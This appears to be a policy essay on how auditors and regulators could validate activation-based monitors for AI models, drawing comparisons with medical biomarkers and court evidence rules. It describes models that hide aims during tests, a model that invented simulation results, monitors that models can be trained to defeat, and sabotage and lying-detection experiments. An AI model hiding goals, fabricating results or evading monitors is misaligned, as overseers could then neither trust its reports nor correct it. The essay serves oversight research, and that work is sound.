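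These exercises improve on what psychiatrists had, but a staged secret may differ from a real one, just as a mock crime in a lie-detection study may differ from a real crime. The original game also used only one model, which had a secret. Researchers would have to include models without secrets to learn how often auditors report secrets that aren't there, as medical studies do by including healthy people.

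Published exercises also become less useful once models have been trained on text about them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their auditor because it had no knowledge of the original game. Later models may be trained on text about it, and so may the models that auditors want to test. Hippocampal size doesn't have this problem as a measure, because patients can't change it by reading about brain scans.

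### A subject that its maker keeps replacing

The amyloid plaques that pathologists examined in 2013 were the same kind that doctors wanted to detect in 2023, so evidence about the scans could build up over ten years. Evidence about a particular AI model goes out of date much sooner. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 is dated 24 July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September. The cards are 45 and 39 days apart, while qualifying a biomarker with the FDA takes years.

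Developers can rebuild and retest a probe quickly, so a gap between the model studied and the model in use is less damaging than it looks. But researchers may still end up studying a model that nobody uses. Anthropic's September analysis of Mythos 5.1's internals took all its activations from an early version of the model. It found cases in which the model had made something up and seemed to represent it internally as false, such as the results of a simulation it had never run. To apply these findings to the released version, readers have to assume that it is similar.

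The company that makes an AI model also decides who can test it and how. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself, although outside groups tested the model too. In medicine, Fujirebio also ran the study of its own blood test for Alzheimer's, but it doesn't control access to patients, so a rival could recruit others for its own study. Outside evaluators can't repeat the suppression experiments on a Claude model unless Anthropic lets them. Apollo Research has called for equal access, which would include the tools for these experiments.

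A developer's control over training can also lead it, without any intent to cheat, to select a flawed model that passes its tests by luck. Suppose the developer runs the same tests on successive versions of a model and keeps training until one passes. If each flawed version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, and the results are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will pass. Brain-imaging researchers who tried many analyses and published the best one made much the same mistake, but they could repeat the chosen analysis on new patients, whereas a developer would need new tests that had played no part in the training.

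Training can also change what a monitor reads. Anthropic compared versions of Mythos Preview and found that the same internal pattern often had different effects on behaviour at different stages of training, though nobody had intended this. Developers can also train models in ways that defeat monitors. Amyloid plaques, by contrast, do not become harder to see when doctors start to rely on the scans.

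## What should an auditor or regulator require before relying on a monitor?

Seth and Sankarapu, of the AI company Lexsi Labs, have made the most specific proposal for using a model's activations in audits. They suggest starting with a voluntary pilot rather than a legal requirement. AI companies would let outside evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR, test a model's behaviour and would also give them evidence from inside the model.

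### A voluntary pilot

Each audit would start from a claim that the evaluator can check on its own test examples. Seth and Sankarapu use the example that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The company would support the claim with three pieces of evidence:

- a probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt is one the model should refuse
- an experiment in which the model refuses less often after researchers disable particular components
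- a comparison showing that the probe's direction, or the components, emerged during safety training

The evaluator or an independent body would set minimum scores in advance. The probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95, and disabling the components would have to change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations. The company and the evaluator could agree on higher minimums but not lower ones.

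The evaluator would then repeat the analyses in a secure enclave, hardware that lets someone run a model without being able to copy it. A fixed limit on computing, such as one day on a single H100 chip, would stop the evaluator from trying analysis after analysis until one failed. The evaluator would publish the result whether or not it matched the company's findings. Rules like these might have prevented many of the inflated results in brain imaging.

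Seth and Sankarapu think enclaves can already handle probes on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not the full set of tests on the largest models. They hope that by 2028 a company's submission under the EU AI Act could include a certificate from a 72-hour audit of this kind.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that good behavioural tests are enough for properties such as bias or a specific ability, but not for hidden aims, because a model that hides an aim during a test leaves the same record as a model without one. The objection they consider strongest is that a probe's result might reproduce perfectly while the probe tracks the wrong thing, so regulators would replace one weak assurance with another. They reply that three different kinds of evidence together are less likely to mislead than one alone, and that if the pilot fails, governments should ask companies to prove less. They acknowledge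 that a company could train a model to pass the probe test without the probed pattern affecting what the model does in use.

These are reasonable answers, but the pilot doesn't address the problem that motivated it. Seth and Sankarapu want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, yet they require a claim that the evaluator can settle with test examples, and nobody has good enough examples for hidden objectives. An evaluator can largely test their bioweapons claim by sending prompts. The three pieces of evidence are also less independent than they look, because the training comparison may reuse the probe's direction and the company may use the same labelled examples for all three.

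### What an AUROC of 0.95 would allow

The minimum AUROC of 0.95 draws on the results of Apollo Research's deception probe. If the scores of harmless cases and true cases follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 puts their averages about 2.33 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags only 1% of harmless cases is also about 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average, so it falls at the average score of the true cases, and the monitor catches half of them.

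Suppose that such a monitor checks 100,000 cases, of which 100 are true cases:

| False-positive rate | True cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75 | 4,995 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 50 | 999 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 22 | 100 | 18% |

Seth and Sankarapu would use the probe as evidence about a model, not to raise alarms, but a regulator who needed a minimum standard for monitors might well borrow the number. Real scores may also not follow bell curves, in which case the monitor may catch far fewer cases, as in Gao's test with planted instructions.

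A high AUROC doesn't show what a probe detects, either. The compliance probe that Seth, Sankarapu and their colleagues later built would have narrowly passed the proposed minimum, although its output depended little on the rule it was supposed to apply.

A better standard would start from the number of alarms people can review. A company with 10 million conversations a day and enough staff to check 500 false alarms a day would need to set its monitor's threshold so that the false-positive rate is at most 0.005%. Under the bell-curve assumption, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch only about 6% of true cases at that threshold. The regulator should ask for the detection rate at that threshold, with its margin of error, and the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic.

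Medical AI developers already have to deal with false alarms from repeated checks. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes a safety check on a mental health chatbot, in which another AI judged each session four times. Clinicians at first reviewed every session flagged at least once, but they could not keep up with the false alarms, so the team raised the requirement to three flags out of four. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) includes a checklist for developers of medical alerts, which calls for reporting the number of false alerts per patient over time and accounting for repeated checks on the same patient. For AI agents, the equivalent measure would be false alarms per task.

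### Audit reports that cite the wrong evidence

Even when a tool reads a model's activations correctly, an auditor can misuse the result. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested this using a language model as the auditor. The auditor wrote a report on what each of 60 passages from laws and policies required, citing the evidence it had received. Yoo repeated this with ten kinds of evidence, for 600 reports in all.

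Some of the evidence consisted of extracts and notes from the passage. The internal evidence came from a second model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the same passage, and included readable labels for patterns in its activations. As a null control, Yoo also gave the auditor internal evidence from a different passage without telling it. Human reviewers scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5:

| Evidence given to the auditor | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
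|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The auditor cited about 10 items per report when it had internal evidence and about 4 when it had only extracts. But with internal evidence, its claims were less closely tied to the passage, and it cited nearly as many items when that evidence came from the wrong passage. In that control, the reviewers rated 39 of the 60 reports largely correct despite serious misuse of the evidence. Only 3 of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak.

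The auditor could get the right answer by reading the passage and then cite irrelevant evidence for it. Someone who checked only whether the conclusion sounded right would miss the problem. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, warned that "explanation theater", meaning persuasive accounts of a model's workings that fail under scrutiny, could give auditors false confidence.

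Yoo's auditor was a small language model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and a stronger model or a person might have noticed the mismatch. Internal evidence also had little to add because the passage already contained the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that internal evidence makes audits worse in general. Reports based on both kinds of evidence were the most useful, though the auditor then had about seven times as many items as with the extracts alone. The control is worth copying, and an audit team could do so by occasionally inserting evidence from another model into its own process and checking whether anyone objects.

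### A qualification process for monitors

The FDA's programme for biomarkers and the better medical studies suggest six requirements for an activation monitor.

The developer should first state the monitor's context of use: what it detects, in which model and traffic, and what happens after an alarm. Otherwise a company could present good results on cyberattack requests as evidence that its probes can detect deception. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that evidence for one use of a test's results does not carry over to other uses. On this view, even applying the same results at a new base rate is a new use that needs its own evidence.

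Before the final test, the developer should lock the probe and its threshold. Otherwise the developer could exaggerate the results, like the studies that Vul's team criticised, or repeat the test until the probe passed, as the expert in *Semrau* was free to do. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a plan for testing AI that looks for prostate cancer in MRI scans, is a good example to follow. The researchers will fix the AI's weights and thresholds using one group of patients, then test it on five others without adjusting anything. Two of the five groups come from population screening, where cancer is usually rarer than among patients already suspected of having it.

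Someone other than the developer should run this test, on data the developer did not choose. Models of depression and schizophrenia often failed on new patients, and medical imaging AI has a similar record. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) cites a review in which 70 of 86 algorithms did worse on outside data, about a quarter of them substantially. An outside tester can also find simpler faults. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports a rerun of saved probes for seven models. Five probes came within two percentage points of their reported results, but one stopped only 12% of attacks instead of the reported 82%. Retraining it on the original examples restored it to 80%. The test used only 40 attacks, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

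The tester should also compare the monitor with a system that reads the transcript, since a similar comparison undercut the best brain-scan model in the ADHD-200 competition. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that access to a model's internals has helped less than researchers hoped when the transcript already settles the answer. It also describes a useful measure from Parrack and colleagues, who give a text monitor the scores from a probe of the model's internals and see how much the monitor improves.

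Any comparison between probes and text monitors has to be fair to both. In the sabotage tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, the best probes beat the best text monitors by at most 0.01 AUROC. But the text monitors could not see the agent's written reasoning, so the tests don't show whether probes would beat a monitor that could. A probe that only matches a text monitor may still be worth having, because it takes far less compute to run.

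Hollinsworth's team also built a test that no monitor could pass by reading transcripts alone. Two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one was lying. Their transcripts had the same structure once the researchers removed the written reasoning. A probe distinguished the two models with an AUROC of 0.995 and caught 94% of the lies at a 3% false positive rate. This is the best case for reading activations, although the researchers knew which model was lying only because they knew how each had been trained.

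After a model update, the developer should retest the monitor before relying on it. Duan recommends doing this by default after fine-tuning, and found that developers can predict which monitors are most likely to fail and check those first. Updates that make a model safer need particular attention. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that, for a comparable amount of training, safety fine-tuning changed a probe's error rates at a fixed threshold more than general fine-tuning did.

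Finally, an auditor or regulator should require evidence that acting on the alarms helps. Doctors lacked such evidence when they prescribed drugs to suppress premature heartbeats. An AI company can test this more easily than a hospital can. It could switch the monitor on for a random half of its traffic and compare the number of successful attacks, abandoned tasks and wrongly blocked users in each half. To count successful attacks fairly, it would need a separate check applied the same way to both halves.

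### How much each use demands

Few uses need all six requirements in full. The burden depends mostly on what happens when the monitor is wrong:

| Use | Main cost of an error | What to require |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing transcripts for a closer look | Wasted time | More true cases found than with other methods at the same cost |
| Blocking a request | A legitimate user gets no help | Outside validation, a locked threshold and a second check |
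| Accusing or penalising someone | An unjust penalty | All six requirements, and evidence that does not come from the monitor |
| Certifying that a model has no hidden aims | A dangerous model goes into use | A measured detection rate for hidden aims, which nobody can yet provide |

At the 1% setting, the monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 raises about 20 false alarms for each true one. It is worth using only if catching one true case does more good than 20 false alarms do harm. Medical researchers use a similar comparison, called net benefit, and the prostate study will report it. The monitor easily passes if a false alarm takes up a few seconds of another model's time, but it may not if each one locks a customer out of an account.

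A second check can raise the share of alarms that are true. If it confirms 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's, it would reduce the 50 true alarms and 999 false ones to 45 and 10. About 82% of the remaining alarms would be true, which may be enough to justify blocking a request.

Certification is much harder because the auditor has to draw a conclusion from the absence of alarms. *Beyond Simulations* uses a standard rule of thumb for this. If a reliable check finds no cases among *n* randomly chosen conversations, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. For 600 conversations, that limit is 0.5%. If the monitor catches only half of all cases, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ *n*, even if it never raises a false alarm. With that monitor, an auditor would need about 6 million conversations without an alarm to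 show that a model acts on a hidden aim less than once in a million conversations.

Even this assumes that the auditor knows how often the monitor detects hidden aims, and that the conversations include the situations in which the model would act on such an aim. A model could have a hidden aim but act on it only in situations that never arise in the sample. Seth and Sankarapu accept that current methods for examining a model's internals are not mature enough to provide this assurance on their own.

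### Machine-generated evidence in American courts

A monitor's output could also become evidence in a lawsuit. When an expert witness relies on an AI system, American federal courts can already examine the system's reliability under Rule 702, the expert-testimony rule that reflects *Daubert*. Rule 702 leaves a gap when no expert testifies. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) quotes law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who tells the court that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

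To close this gap, a federal advisory committee proposed Rule 707, which would apply the standards for expert witnesses to machine-generated evidence. The public comment period closed in February 2026. The law firm Proskauer reports that the Justice Department thought the existing rule was enough, while the American Association for Justice feared that the new one would cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage.

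In May the committee rewrote the draft but did not put it forward. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Judge Jesse Furman (2026) explains that the new version would ordinarily require an expert to show how the AI reliably produced its result. In exceptional cases a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The draft note to judges lists questions that resemble the requirements for monitors above: whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether someone else could reproduce the output.

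Proposed Rule 707 may never take effect. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* put the earliest possible date more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Unless the rule takes effect, judges can use the draft's questions as a guide but don't have to ask them.

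### The case against waiting

Regulators who wait for full validation must rely on something else in the meantime, which may be worse. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, complain that outside testing of AI models mostly amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe. They argue that early decisions about audits will shape industry norms, so a delay could make poor practices much harder to change later. They would start with the most advanced models and the riskiest uses. As precedents, they cite the outside assessments the EU requires for high-risk medical devices and its audits of large online platforms.

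There is a strong case for giving auditors access to models now, because behavioural tests have a serious weakness if models recognise them, and nobody can validate a monitor without access to the model it watches. These reasons give much weaker support for relying on a monitor's results. A regulator can require a company to share its model's activations and publish its monitor's error rates, and still refuse to let the company drop other safety measures when the monitor finds nothing.

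Medicare's decision to pay for amyloid PET only within approved studies is a useful precedent. It delayed wider coverage for years, which hurt some patients, but it gave researchers data on thousands of people. An AI regulator could accept a monitor's results as supporting evidence if the company gives outside evaluators the monitor's alarms, reviewers' findings on those alarms, and any failed tests.

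Such an arrangement should have an end date, or regulators may keep accepting the evidence out of habit. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if, over two or three years, pilots showed that internal evidence was no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling an aligned model from a sophisticated misaligned one. A regulator could sensibly write that condition into the pilot from the start.
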